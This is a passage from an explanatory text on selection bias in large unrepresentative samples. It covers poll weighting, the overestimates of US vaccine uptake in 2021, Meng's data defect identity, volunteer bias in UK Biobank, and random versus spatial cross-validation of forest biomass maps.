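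where N is the size of the population. The number of respondents does not appear. The weights can repair any imbalance *between* cells, even one as extreme as 93% men, but they leave differences *within* cells untouched. In 1936, people with the same past vote replied at very different rates depending on whether they now supported Roosevelt. In 2012, the main reasons for a person's being in the sample were probably age, sex and an interest in video games. The first two were among the cell characteristics, and the third may have had little to do with voting once the other characteristics were taken into account.

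The choice of weighting characteristics matters more than their number. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. After Obama's poor first debate, his supporters became less willing to respond, and many polls reported a large swing to Romney. Weighting by demographics such as age and sex did not remove this false swing, because Democrats and Republicans of the same age and sex responded at different rates. Adding party, ideology and past vote to the weights removed most of it. Gelman reports strong evidence of the same problem in polls from 2016.

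A large sample helps here indirectly. Wang and colleagues note that the assumption is reasonable only when the cells are fine enough, and fine cells need many respondents or a good model to fill them. Cerina and Duch, in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, observe that recent successes with unrepresentative samples have relied on large samples, high-quality data or both. But researchers cannot divide a sample by a characteristic the survey did not record. The *Digest* had more than two million replies, enough to fill thousands of cells, but its cards had no question about how angry people were about the New Deal.

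Like the i.i.d. assumption, this assumption cannot be tested on the sample alone. Both the *Digest*'s failure and the Xbox poll's success became clear only when the votes were counted. Wang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for local elections and surveys of social attitudes, where good traditional polls are scarce, but for attitudes there will be no election result to check the estimates against.

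## US vaccination surveys in 2021

Unlike most surveys, those of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked against an official figure, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses given across the country. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults. By mid-May 2021, the survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points, while the one with about 1,000 responses overestimated it by 4.2 points.

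### Three surveys and an official count

Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook ran the largest survey, mainly to track symptoms. The US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey, and the polling company Ipsos ran the smallest survey for the news site Axios. The response rates come from a 2021 preprint by Bradley and colleagues, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*.

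| | Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 a wave |
| Sampling frame | Active Facebook users | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had | A standing panel, recruited by post from random addresses |
| Invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, sometimes party |
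| Overestimate in mid-May (points) | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |

The CDC's count rose by about 5% as late reports arrived, and Bradley and colleagues used the revised figures. If these were still wrong by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 percentage points, Household Pulse's between 11 and 17, and Axios–Ipsos's between 1 and 7.

The surveys' margins of error included none of this uncertainty. The Facebook survey's margin was about 0.2 points. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos were far wider and contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

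### Recruitment and weighting

All three surveys used random selection at some stage. Facebook drew a new random sample of its users every day. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) describes how the invitation appeared at the top of their news feeds. The Census Bureau drew households at random from its list but had contact details for only about 81% of them. Ipsos could reach any address by post and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. The surveys therefore differed less in how they selected people than in whom their sampling frames missed and who ignored the invitation.

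People with no education beyond high school make up 39% of American adults, but before weighting they were 35% of Axios–Ipsos respondents, 19% of Facebook's and 14% of Household Pulse's. Household Pulse corrected for this by weighting on education. The Facebook survey did not, and the group's share was still only 21% after weighting. Less educated people were less likely to have had the vaccine, so underrepresenting them raised the survey's estimate of vaccination.

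That can't be the main explanation, because Household Pulse weighted on both education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues tested two other explanations on the Axios–Ipsos wave of 22 March, which had 995 respondents. Removing the 21 people who had no internet connection of their own raised the estimate by half a point. Reweighting all 995 respondents using only the Facebook survey's age and gender groups raised it by one point, to 2 points above the official figure. The Facebook survey's own estimate was 11 points too high at the time.

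Most of the gap must have come from factors that these adjustments missed. Bradley and colleagues suggest political views and rural residence, which neither large survey used in its weights. More generally, people who wanted the vaccine may have been more willing to answer a survey about COVID-19 than others of the same age, sex and education. As with the *Literary Digest*'s replies, weighting cannot correct such a difference within a group.

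The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that the Axios–Ipsos wording made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly. Nobody tested the three surveys' wordings against each other, but the pollster YouGov compared two wordings of its own within the same poll, and the results differed by about 14 points, according to the preprint by Bradley and colleagues.

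A small sample did not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three more online polls, and two missed the official figure, both by underestimating it. One was the Harris Poll, which had about 2,000 respondents per wave and used wording similar to that which had produced YouGov's low figures.

### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, had already derived an identity that separates the effect of a sample's size from the effect of how it was selected. Take a population of N people. Let Yᵢ be 1 if person i has had the vaccine and 0 otherwise, and let Sᵢ be 1 if that person's answer is in the data and 0 otherwise. The sample has n people, and f now stands for the fraction sampled, n/N. Write Ȳ for the population's average and ȳ for the sample's. The derivation takes four steps:

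1. The sample average adds up Y over the people in the sample and divides by their number: ȳ = Σ SᵢYᵢ / Σ Sᵢ.
2. Divide the top and bottom by N. The bottom becomes f, and the top becomes the average of S times Y over the whole population: ȳ = avg(SY) / f.
3. Subtract the true average. Since the average of S is f, the numerator is now the covariance of S and Y: ȳ − Ȳ = (avg(SY) − f · Ȳ) / f = Cov(S, Y) / f.
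4. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)), because S is 1 for a fraction f of the population and 0 for the rest.

Putting the last two steps together gives

ȳ − Ȳ = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population and ρ, the correlation between S and Y, is the data defect correlation. The identity is pure algebra. It involves no probabilities and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true. Meng also gives a version for weighted averages, in which each person's weight multiplies S.

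In mid-March, the Facebook survey had 249,954 responses from a population of 255 million adults and put uptake at 46%, when the official figure was 35.2%. The sampled fraction was just under one in a thousand, so the middle term is about 32, and σ is 0.48. If we treat the 46% as an unweighted average, a ρ of only 0.007 is enough to produce the 10.8-point error.

In most research, a correlation of 0.007 would be treated as zero, but it is much larger than a simple random sample typically produces. In such a sample, ρ varies around zero with a typical size of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.00006 for 255 million people. Random selection makes the correlation small enough to offset the large middle term, and few other ways of collecting data do this.

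### How 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

The identity also gives the effective sample size. A simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of σ²/m, if we ignore a small correction for sampling without replacement. The squared error of the sample in hand is ρ² · ((1 − f)/f) · σ². Setting the two equal cancels σ², which leaves

m = (f/(1 − f)) · (1/ρ²)

For the Facebook survey in mid-March, m is about 20. Dividing σ² by the squared error gives the same number and is often quicker. In mid-May, when roughly 60% of adults had had a first dose, σ² was 0.24 and the error was 0.17, so m was about 8, meaning that a random sample of eight people would typically have an error just as large. Bradley and colleagues, who account for the survey's weights, report that its effective sample size was already below 10 in April.

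Survey statisticians have long used a different quantity that is also called effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the usual version, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, accounts for the variance that unequal weights add but not for selection bias. Kish's method divides the number of answers by the design effect, which is the ratio of the variance under the actual design to the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The Facebook survey's weights had a design effect of about 1.5, so its 250,000 answers had an effective sample size of about 170,000 by this method.

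Meng's own example was the 2016 presidential election. He guessed that the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together had answers from at most 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, he compared a large election survey with each state's results, using only respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. The estimated correlation between being in the survey and voting for Donald Trump was around −0.005. With f at 0.01, the effective sample size is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400.

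This correlation is easier to understand as a difference in response rates. Suppose that voters are evenly split and 1% of them answer. A correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's share in the polls is then 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. That is the typical error of a random sample of 400 answers. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points.

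Meng calls this the *big data paradox*: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Bradley and colleagues write that more data magnifies the effect of bias, but it does so only relative to the margin of error. With a constant bias of 2.5 points, a 95% interval contains the true value about 92% of the time for a sample of 100 people, 65% of the time for 1,000, and almost never for 10,000. The estimate from 10,000 people is still the most accurate of the three on average.

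Size does reduce the error when the sample covers most of the population, because the middle term of the identity then approaches zero. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. But coverage has to be very high for size to help much. With a ρ of 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400.

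### Does a larger population make the error worse?

Meng draws a further conclusion, which he calls the *law of large populations*. Divide the identity by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size, which is σ · √((1 − f)/n) · √(N/(N − 1)). Nearly everything cancels:

(ȳ − Ȳ) / (standard error under random sampling) = ρ · √(N − 1)

If ρ stays fixed, the error relative to this benchmark grows with the square root of the population. With a ρ of 0.005, the error would be nearly 19 standard errors in California (about 14 million voters in 2016) and 6 in Oklahoma (1.4 million).

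Meng tested this on the 50 states and Washington, D.C. by plotting the logarithm of the relative error against the logarithm of the number of voters. The slope should be 0.5 if ρ is the same everywhere and 0 under random sampling. He found a slope of 0.44 (standard error 0.09) for Trump's share of the vote and 0.15 (standard error 0.16) for Hillary Clinton's. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a paper on the 2024 election, describes the same test and states explicitly that the slope should be 0.5 if the correlation stays roughly constant.

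There is often little reason to expect a constant correlation. Suppose instead that one kind of case enters the sample at a fixed multiple of another's rate. Let p be the share of the population with Y = 1. People with Y = 0 enter at rate r, and people with Y = 1 enter at rate c · r. Then, apart from sampling error,

f = r · (1 − p + cp)

ȳ = cp / (1 − p + cp)

ȳ − Ȳ = (c − 1) · p(1 − p) / (1 − p + cp)

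The rate r has cancelled out of the error, and neither n nor N appears in it. Setting this error equal to Meng's identity, with σ = √(p(1 − p)), and solving for the correlation gives

ρ = [(c − 1) · √(p(1 − p)) / (1 − p + cp)] · √(f/(1 − f))

The part in square brackets is constant, so for small samples ρ shrinks in proportion to the square root of f. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the square of that constant. For the test in which a model solves 80% of cases and solved cases enter at twice the rate of failed ones, the effective sample size is again 20, whatever the size of the test or the population.

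Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 voters in Oklahoma and 1,000 in California, and one candidate is equally popular in both states, with supporters who are equally reluctant to answer. The bias and the standard error, in percentage points, are then the same in both states, and so is their ratio. The correlation between answering and supporting the candidate is about three times smaller in California, which exactly offsets the effect of the larger population.

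If the pollster instead interviews one voter in a thousand, the California sample is ten times larger. Its standard error is about three times smaller, so the relative error is three times larger even though the bias in points has not changed. Meng's theorem keeps the sampled fraction fixed as the population grows, and national surveys usually sample a similar fraction of every state, so his test can't separate the effect of a larger population from that of a larger sample. The slope of 0.44 is good evidence that Trump's supporters were under-represented in much the same way across the country, but not that polls missed by more points in large states.

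A fixed correlation does make sense when a survey is open to everyone and people decide for themselves whether to answer. Bradley and colleagues prove in their preprint that if each person's chance of responding depends only on Y, f and ρ approach constants as the population grows. For surveys that invite a limited number of people, they recommend using the size of the group at the stage where selection stops being random. For Household Pulse, that group might be all 255 million adults, if households without contact details differ from the rest, or only the million people who were invited. For Axios–Ipsos, it might be as few as 2,000 people.

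A comparison with India shows how misleading the correlation can be on its own. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, checked the Indian version of the Facebook survey against the government's vaccination records. These are their median weekly figures, for periods in which uptake was similar in the two countries:

| | United States | India |
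|---|---|---|
| Answers a week (average) | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Overestimate (points) | 12.9 | 38.5 |
| Data defect correlation | 0.0079 | 0.0040 |
| Effective sample size | 15 | 2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the correlations that selection bias was stronger in the American survey. However, the Indian survey reached only about one adult in 50,000, compared with one in 1,100 in the United States, and a smaller fraction lowers the correlation even if selection is equally strong. The multiple c, which is the odds of vaccination in the sample divided by the odds in the population, is a better guide, and by this measure selection was much stronger in India. On the average figures for each country, and if selection caused the whole error, vaccinated people were about 1.6 times as likely as others to be in the American data and 4.7 times as likely to be in the Indian data.

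### When there is no official count

Everyone in a sample has S = 1, so the sample alone contains no direct information about how S and Y are related. An analyst therefore cannot use it alone to estimate ρ, calculate the error from the identity and subtract it. Meng proposes borrowing ρ from a similar study whose result is known, such as a poll from the previous election. This works only if people's reasons for responding stay the same, and those reasons changed between the *Digest* polls of 1932 and 1936.

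Bradley and colleagues tried to use the error in one survey answer to infer the error in others from the same survey. Every adult was either vaccinated, willing to have the vaccine or hesitant, so the covariances of these three answers with S must add up to zero. Too many vaccinated people in the sample therefore means too few from the other two groups combined, but the data do not show which group is underrepresented. If the missing people were mainly hesitant, Bradley and colleagues estimate that hesitancy in May was 31–33%, almost double what the large surveys reported. If they were mainly willing people who had not yet been able to get a dose, up to 21% of adults were in that position. A health department would want to respond to these two situations quite differently.

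Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that when an analyst works backwards from the total error to ρ, the result includes error from false answers. They imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. The calculated ρ would be large even though the selection was flawless. Errors can also cancel, so a small ρ does not prove that a survey is sound. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure is not strictly a correlation when people misreport. Their effective sample size is still a valid summary of the total error, but it doesn't identify the cause.

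### Levels, changes and comparisons

Reinhart and Tibshirani's main defence is that they built the survey to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county. A constant bias cancels when one week's figure is subtracted from another's. For vaccination, however, the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

They show that this can happen even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. Their model has two equal-sized groups, and members of the second are half as likely to be vaccinated as members of the first and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When uptake is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, the true figure is 15% and the survey gives 18%. When uptake reaches 80% and 40%, the true figure is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The survey's figure is always 1.2 times the true one, so it overestimates every increase by a fifth.

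The real survey behaved similarly. In Yang and colleagues' US data, official uptake rose from 15.6% in February to 61.9% in mid-May. The survey's estimate rose from 20.7% to 76.9%, an increase about a fifth too large. Bradley and colleagues cite this steeper rise as evidence that the survey was unreliable for trends as well as levels.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic, because the survey's effective sample size was 10,113 for the weekly change in uptake and only 15 for its level. In India, the figures were 1,922 and 2. These results are compatible with the steeper slope, because the typical error in a weekly American change was 0.7 points and uptake rose by only about 3.6 points a week, so the error was again about a fifth of the change. The effective size is large because random samples are also poor at measuring small changes. With 1,000 new random respondents each week, the typical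 error in a weekly change would be 2.2 points. The Facebook survey's size was therefore an advantage for measuring weekly changes, although its errors were mostly in the same direction and added up over the months.

The surveys ranked states more accurately as differences in vaccine uptake between states grew. In late March, Kendall's τ between the official ranking and the survey's was 0.31 for Facebook and 0.26 for Household Pulse, so more than a third of the pairs of states were in the wrong order. By May, τ had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, and 11–13% of pairs were wrong. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that uptake in March ranged only from about 20% to 40% across the states, which made them hard to rank by any method. In their simulations, a national random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the Facebook survey's March ranking, whereas a sample of 20 could not include every state.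 The bias in the national figure was still growing over these weeks, but it was similar enough across states to preserve most of the ranking.

Differences between groups are harder to judge. According to the CDC's records, uptake was about 7 points higher among American women than among men, and the Facebook survey put the gap at 5. Yang and colleagues calculate an effective sample size of 1,999 for this comparison. For education and race, the March figures in the preprint allow only a comparison between the surveys:

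| Gap in uptake, March 2021 (points) | Axios–Ipsos | Household Pulse | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with postgraduate degrees over people with a high-school education | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| White adults over Black adults | 13 | 8 | 4 |

The surveys found fairly similar gaps between education levels, although their estimates for each level differ by 12 to 26 points. Their racial gaps are less consistent. The Axios–Ipsos wave had only about 100 Black respondents, so its racial gap has a margin of error of about 9 points and is too imprecise to resolve the disagreement. Selection bias cancels out of a gap between two groups only if it shifts both groups' estimates by the same amount.

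Researchers have nevertheless used the Facebook survey widely to study such relations. In *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, Nguyen, Yardi and colleagues (2022) found higher uptake among people with more education and lower uptake among Black than White respondents once all adults were eligible. The other two surveys support the direction of both findings, but the size of the racial gap is much less certain than one would expect from 13 million responses.

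The same survey could be sound for one question and misleading for another, so Bradley and colleagues want researchers to justify each use separately. In an example that Reinhart and Tibshirani describe, researchers studying the effects of in-person schooling first compared the survey's answers about schools with two datasets collected directly from school districts, and found good agreement.

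## UK Biobank: half a million volunteers

UK Biobank is a health study that recruited about 500,000 people in Britain between 2006 and 2010 and has followed them through their medical records since. Only one in eighteen of the people it invited took part, and they were healthier and wealthier than the population they came from. Some epidemiologists argue that this hardly matters, because the study's purpose is to find causes of disease rather than to describe the British public. Comparisons with other data have supported this view for several major causes of death, but have also shown that some associations in Biobank are much too weak or even in the wrong direction.

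### Who joined

*Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project recruited its volunteers. The organizers wrote to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres. Of these, 503,317 (5.45%) joined. They answered long questionnaires, gave biological samples and let staff measure them. The organizers saved money by not contacting undecided people a second time. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank against representative, general population* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project came in under budget and ahead of schedule.

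The sampling frame was much better than the *Literary Digest*'s, so most of the selection happened when people decided whether to reply. About 9% of people aged 60 or over joined, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Fry and colleagues compared the participants with the census and with the Health Survey for England, which interviews a random sample of the population each year.

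| | UK Biobank (%) | Population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 45–54 who smoke | 15 | 22 |
| Women aged 45–54 who smoke | 11 | 20 |
| Men aged 45–54 with obesity | 25.6 | 31.5 |
| Women aged 45–54 with obesity | 23.0 | 32.2 |
| Men aged 45–54 reporting cardiovascular disease | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| People aged 50–64 who own their home outright | 56.7 | 40.6 |

At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among participants was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. Participants compared worse on a few measures. For example, prostate cancer was more common among them, and participating smokers aged 45 to 54 were more likely than other smokers of that age to smoke at least 20 cigarettes a day.

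UK Biobank's estimate of the smoking rate among men aged 45 to 54 is based on 62,000 men, yet it is 7 percentage points too low. A simple random sample of about 35 men would typically have an error that large. The organizers wanted to learn how smoking and other exposures affect people, not how common smoking is.

### The case against representativeness

Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, accept that opinion polls and public-health planning may need representative samples, but call representativeness "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They point out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters deliberately choose very unusual hamsters. (Gallacher's work had funding from UK Biobank.)

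Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, distinguishes two kinds of generalization. Statistical generalization extends a result from a sample to the population it came from. Scientific generalization means arriving at a correct statement about how nature works, which first requires a fair comparison. If the smokers in a study are poorer than the non-smokers, for instance, poverty may account for some of their extra deaths. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying people who are alike in most other respects, even though such a group resembles the public less.

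Rothman's example is Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking and death among male British doctors. The doctors differed from the world's smokers in sex, class and nationality, among other things. Scientists still applied the findings widely because there was little reason to think smoke acts differently on the lungs of people in other jobs. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, makes the same point about medical trials. Physicians use results from patients whom other doctors treated years earlier, often in other countries, and geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans.

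Even when an effect may differ between groups, researchers can measure the difference more precisely by recruiting equal numbers from each group than by taking a representative sample. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and researchers want to know whether a drug works differently for them. A representative sample of 1,000 people includes about 100 of them. If the researchers recruit 500 people from each group instead, the typical error in the estimated difference between the groups falls by 40%. *HANS*, the language test made of deliberately chosen sentences, had a similar advantage over a random sample of text.

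### A check against representative surveys

Batty and colleagues tested the argument on Biobank. They pooled 18 English and Scottish health surveys, which had an average response rate of 68%, and selected the 89,895 participants in Biobank's age range. They linked both samples to death records and compared their *hazard ratios*, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another.

In Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked. In the surveys, the ratio was 1.99. All 17 risk factors examined were associated with these deaths in the same direction in both sources. Biobank's volunteers had much lower death rates overall than the survey participants, but the rates were lower by similar proportions among smokers and non-smokers, so the ratio barely changed.

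Smoking was less strongly associated with lung cancer deaths in Biobank than in the surveys, and existing cardiovascular disease was more strongly associated with later cardiovascular deaths. The check was fairly coarse. Dividing Biobank's hazard ratio for smoking by that of the surveys gives 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.19, so the data don't rule out an error of 10% in either direction. About a third of the people invited to the surveys had also declined. If people who avoid health studies are missing from both sources, their results could agree even though both are wrong.

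### How volunteering can create a relation

The main reply to Rothman and colleagues was Ebrahim and Davey Smith's *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* (2013). It describes a large American Cancer Society study of volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a study of how their lifestyle affects their health are probably unusual, and may exercise a lot, not smoke and have money. Light drinkers who volunteer may be more typical of light drinkers in general. The study would then have compared unusually healthy heavy drinkers with ordinary light drinkers.

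*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the general problem with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows the other shows heads. Epidemiologists call the bell a *collider*, because the effects of both coins meet there, and call the false relation between the coins *collider bias*. Participation in a volunteer study can also be a collider.

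Suppose half of a population has a degree, half exercises regularly, and the two traits are unrelated. The population then divides into four equal groups of 100,000 people. The table shows who volunteers under two patterns of participation.

| | Each trait adds 4 points to a 1% rate | Each trait triples a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with neither trait | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Volunteers with a degree only | 5,000 | 3,000 |
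| Volunteers who exercise only | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Volunteers with both traits | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of graduates who exercise | 64% | 75% |
| Share of non-graduates who exercise | 83% | 75% |

Under the first pattern, graduates in the sample seem much less likely to exercise than non-graduates, although half of each group exercises in the population. Non-graduates who don't exercise rarely volunteer, so most of the non-graduates in the sample exercise. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same percentages. Under the second pattern, the effects of the two traits on participation multiply exactly, so no false relation appears, although people who exercise are still overrepresented in the sample. There is no particular reason to expect real participation rates to multiply exactly.

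Munafò and colleagues simulated a study of Biobank's size to see how much selective participation could bias results. They gave nine million simulated people a genetic score that affected one trait but had no relation to a second. Both traits affected who joined, and about 500,000 people did. In the most extreme setting, the 95% interval for the relation between the score and the second trait excluded the true value, zero, in all 100 runs. The average error was still tiny, with a difference of one standard deviation in the score going with a difference of 0.008 standard deviations in the second trait. But the standard error with 500,000 people is about 0.0014, so even a bias this small looks like a clear finding. Random error would usually hide it in a sample of 5,000.

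Ebrahim and Davey Smith had feared this result. They expected researchers to publish many small but very precise associations from Biobank, and they mention another study's estimate that people who eat much more processed meat have a 6% higher rate of death from cancer. Batty and colleagues' comparison is reassuring about smoking, which doubles a death rate, but it could not have detected a bias of 6%.

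### How large the distortions are

Two teams measured the distortions by comparing associations in Biobank with those in more representative samples. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024), van Alten, Domingue and colleagues used 687,491 records from the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate, and restricted them to the ages and areas that Biobank had invited. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023), Schoeler, Speed and colleagues used about 22,000 people from the Health Survey for England.

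| Relation | Census or survey | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate of people in poor health, minus that of others (van Alten and colleagues) | −50 points | −30 points |
| Rate of poor health among people born before 1950, minus that of younger people (van Alten and colleagues) | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Correlation between health and employment status (Schoeler and colleagues) | −0.25 | −0.06 |
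| Correlation between health and age (Schoeler and colleagues) | −0.13 | −0.01 |

All 21 relations that van Alten and colleagues examined in UK Biobank differed from those in the census by far more than chance would allow. Older people in Biobank even appeared slightly healthier than younger ones. Illness keeps people away from assessment centres, and if it does so more at older ages, the older people who come will be unusually healthy. People whose health prevents them from working made up 6.9% of the census sample but only 3.3% of Biobank, which would help explain why health and employment are only weakly related in Biobank.

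Both teams then weighted participants on characteristics recorded in both sources to correct the data. In van Alten and colleagues' study, weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in relations between yes-or-no variables and 78% in other relations. In Schoeler and colleagues' study, it removed an average of 91% of the bias in correlations.

These figures overstate how well the weights work, because the teams tested them on the variables they had used to build them. When van Alten and colleagues built the weights without the two variables whose relation they were testing, the weights removed about 69% of the bias. That figure is a better guide to how the weights perform on traits the census doesn't record. Weighting also made the results less precise. After weighting, Biobank's 491,268 participants gave about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000 people, or 32% of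 the original number. Like Kish's effective sample size, this figure doesn't account for any remaining bias.

Van Alten and colleagues suggest that Batty and colleagues found so little wrong because the surveys they used had a lower response rate and because they looked only at deaths. Timing probably matters too. A person's health and job in 2008 could both affect whether they joined that year, but a death in 2014 could not, except through illness that had already begun. When van Alten and colleagues applied their weights to the relations between lifestyle and mortality, only the one for physical activity changed much. Compared with people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week, those who did none died at 1.34 times the rate before weighting and 2.03 times the rate after it. Perhaps the inactive people who volunteered were healthier than most inactive people.

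### Genes that seem to predict sex

Ebrahim and Davey Smith expected genetic studies to avoid most of these problems, because people don't choose their genes and a single variant should have little effect on who volunteers. The simulation Davey Smith later worked on with Munafò cast doubt on this for scores that combine many variants.

Biobank contains direct evidence of the problem. Schoeler and colleagues found that variants outside the sex chromosomes accounted for about 2.1% of the variation in sex among participants, although no known mechanism could make men and women differ in these variants. The likely reason is that some genes influence volunteering differently in men and women. After weighting, the figure fell to 1.2%, which chance could explain. Researchers call an effect that should not exist a *negative control*, and *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in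 Mendelian Randomization Studies* (2026) applies the idea to relations between 19 traits in Biobank. A negative control can reveal selection without outside data, but it doesn't show how much selection has biased other results.

Schoeler and colleagues also ran *genome-wide association studies* (GWAS), which test very many genetic variants (SNPs) for a relation with a trait. Among 1,690 variants with a clear relation to one of 19 traits, weighting reduced the effect by at least a fifth for 25% and increased it by at least a fifth for 17%. They found no evidence that any effect changed direction. Correlations between the genetic influences on two traits changed by 0.07 on average and by 0.31 at most, but only five of the 153 changes were statistically significant. Weighting changed the results for education, diet and smoking more than those for physical measurements such as blood pressure.

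Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, repeated the analysis with their census weights and got a different pattern. For variants already known from other studies, the average effect grew by 18% for alcohol consumption, 11% for years of education and 2% for height, and shrank by 16% for breast cancer. They argue, plausibly, that the census gives better weights than the smaller health survey, but the disagreement also means that the corrected figures depend on the data used for the correction. Weighting again greatly reduced precision. The number of variants with a significant relation to body mass index fell from 1,205 to 127, and nobody yet knows how many of the others were false findings.

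*Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (2026) reports that, in a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, weighting patients by their chance of enrolling recovered 54% more of the variants known from earlier research than an unweighted analysis did. This suggests that weighting moved the results in the right direction.

### Levels and relations

The two sides disagree mostly about relations between variables. Both accept that estimating a *prevalence*, the share of a population with some condition, requires a representative sample or a correction for an unrepresentative one. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (2026), a primer for medical researchers, makes the same distinction between prevalences and relations.

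A relation between an exposure and an outcome can hold despite selective participation, just as the ranking of image classifiers held when the test images changed. If joining depends on smoking alone, the smokers who join still die at the same rate as smokers in general, even if few of them join. If joining also depends on the outcome, or on something else that affects the outcome, the comparison can be biased, as it may have been for the heavy drinkers. Rothman's defence of careful comparison therefore doesn't settle whether volunteer studies can be trusted, because volunteering can itself bias the comparison.

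A relation must also be similar among the people who joined and those who stayed out. Epidemiologists use the term *transportability* for whether an effect found in one group holds in another. Rothman's own paper gives an example, a randomized trial of the drug darbepoetin alfa in 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. The drug raised the risk of stroke from 2% to 4% among patients who had never had one, and from 4% to 12% among those who had. Random assignment made both comparisons fair, but the average effect depends on the mix of patients. If one patient in ten has had a stroke, the drug adds 2.6 percentage points to the average risk, and if half have, it adds 5.

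## Forest biomass maps tested by random and by spatial splits

A map's average error likewise depends on the mix of places included in the average. Ecologists map quantities such as *aboveground biomass*, the mass of living vegetation per hectare of land, by measuring it in some places and training a model to predict it everywhere else from satellite and climate data. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model for central Africa. The model seemed to explain half of the variation in biomass when tested on randomly chosen locations, but almost none when tested far from its training data. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) objected to testing maps far from their training data. The argument has continued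 into 2026 and is mostly about which places a map's average error covers.

### Near-copies in the test set

Both teams used *cross-validation*. An analyst divides the data into several parts, called *folds*, and trains the model once for each fold, leaving that fold out. Each trained model then makes predictions for the omitted fold, so every observation is tested once. In random cross-validation, the analyst assigns observations to folds at random.

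Places that are close together tend to have similar values, which ecologists call *spatial autocorrelation*. In the central African data, biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart. The climate, terrain and satellite variables were correlated over longer distances, roughly 250 to 500 km.

To see how this affects a random split, suppose a region has 100 forest stands of equal size. Biomass is uniform within each stand and unrelated between stands. Surveyors measure ten plots in each of 20 stands. A simple model assigns every location the biomass measured in its own stand, or in the nearest measured stand if its own was not measured. The model is exactly right in the 20 measured stands. If it is wrong by an average of 100 tonnes per hectare in the other 80, the average error over the whole map is 80 tonnes per hectare.

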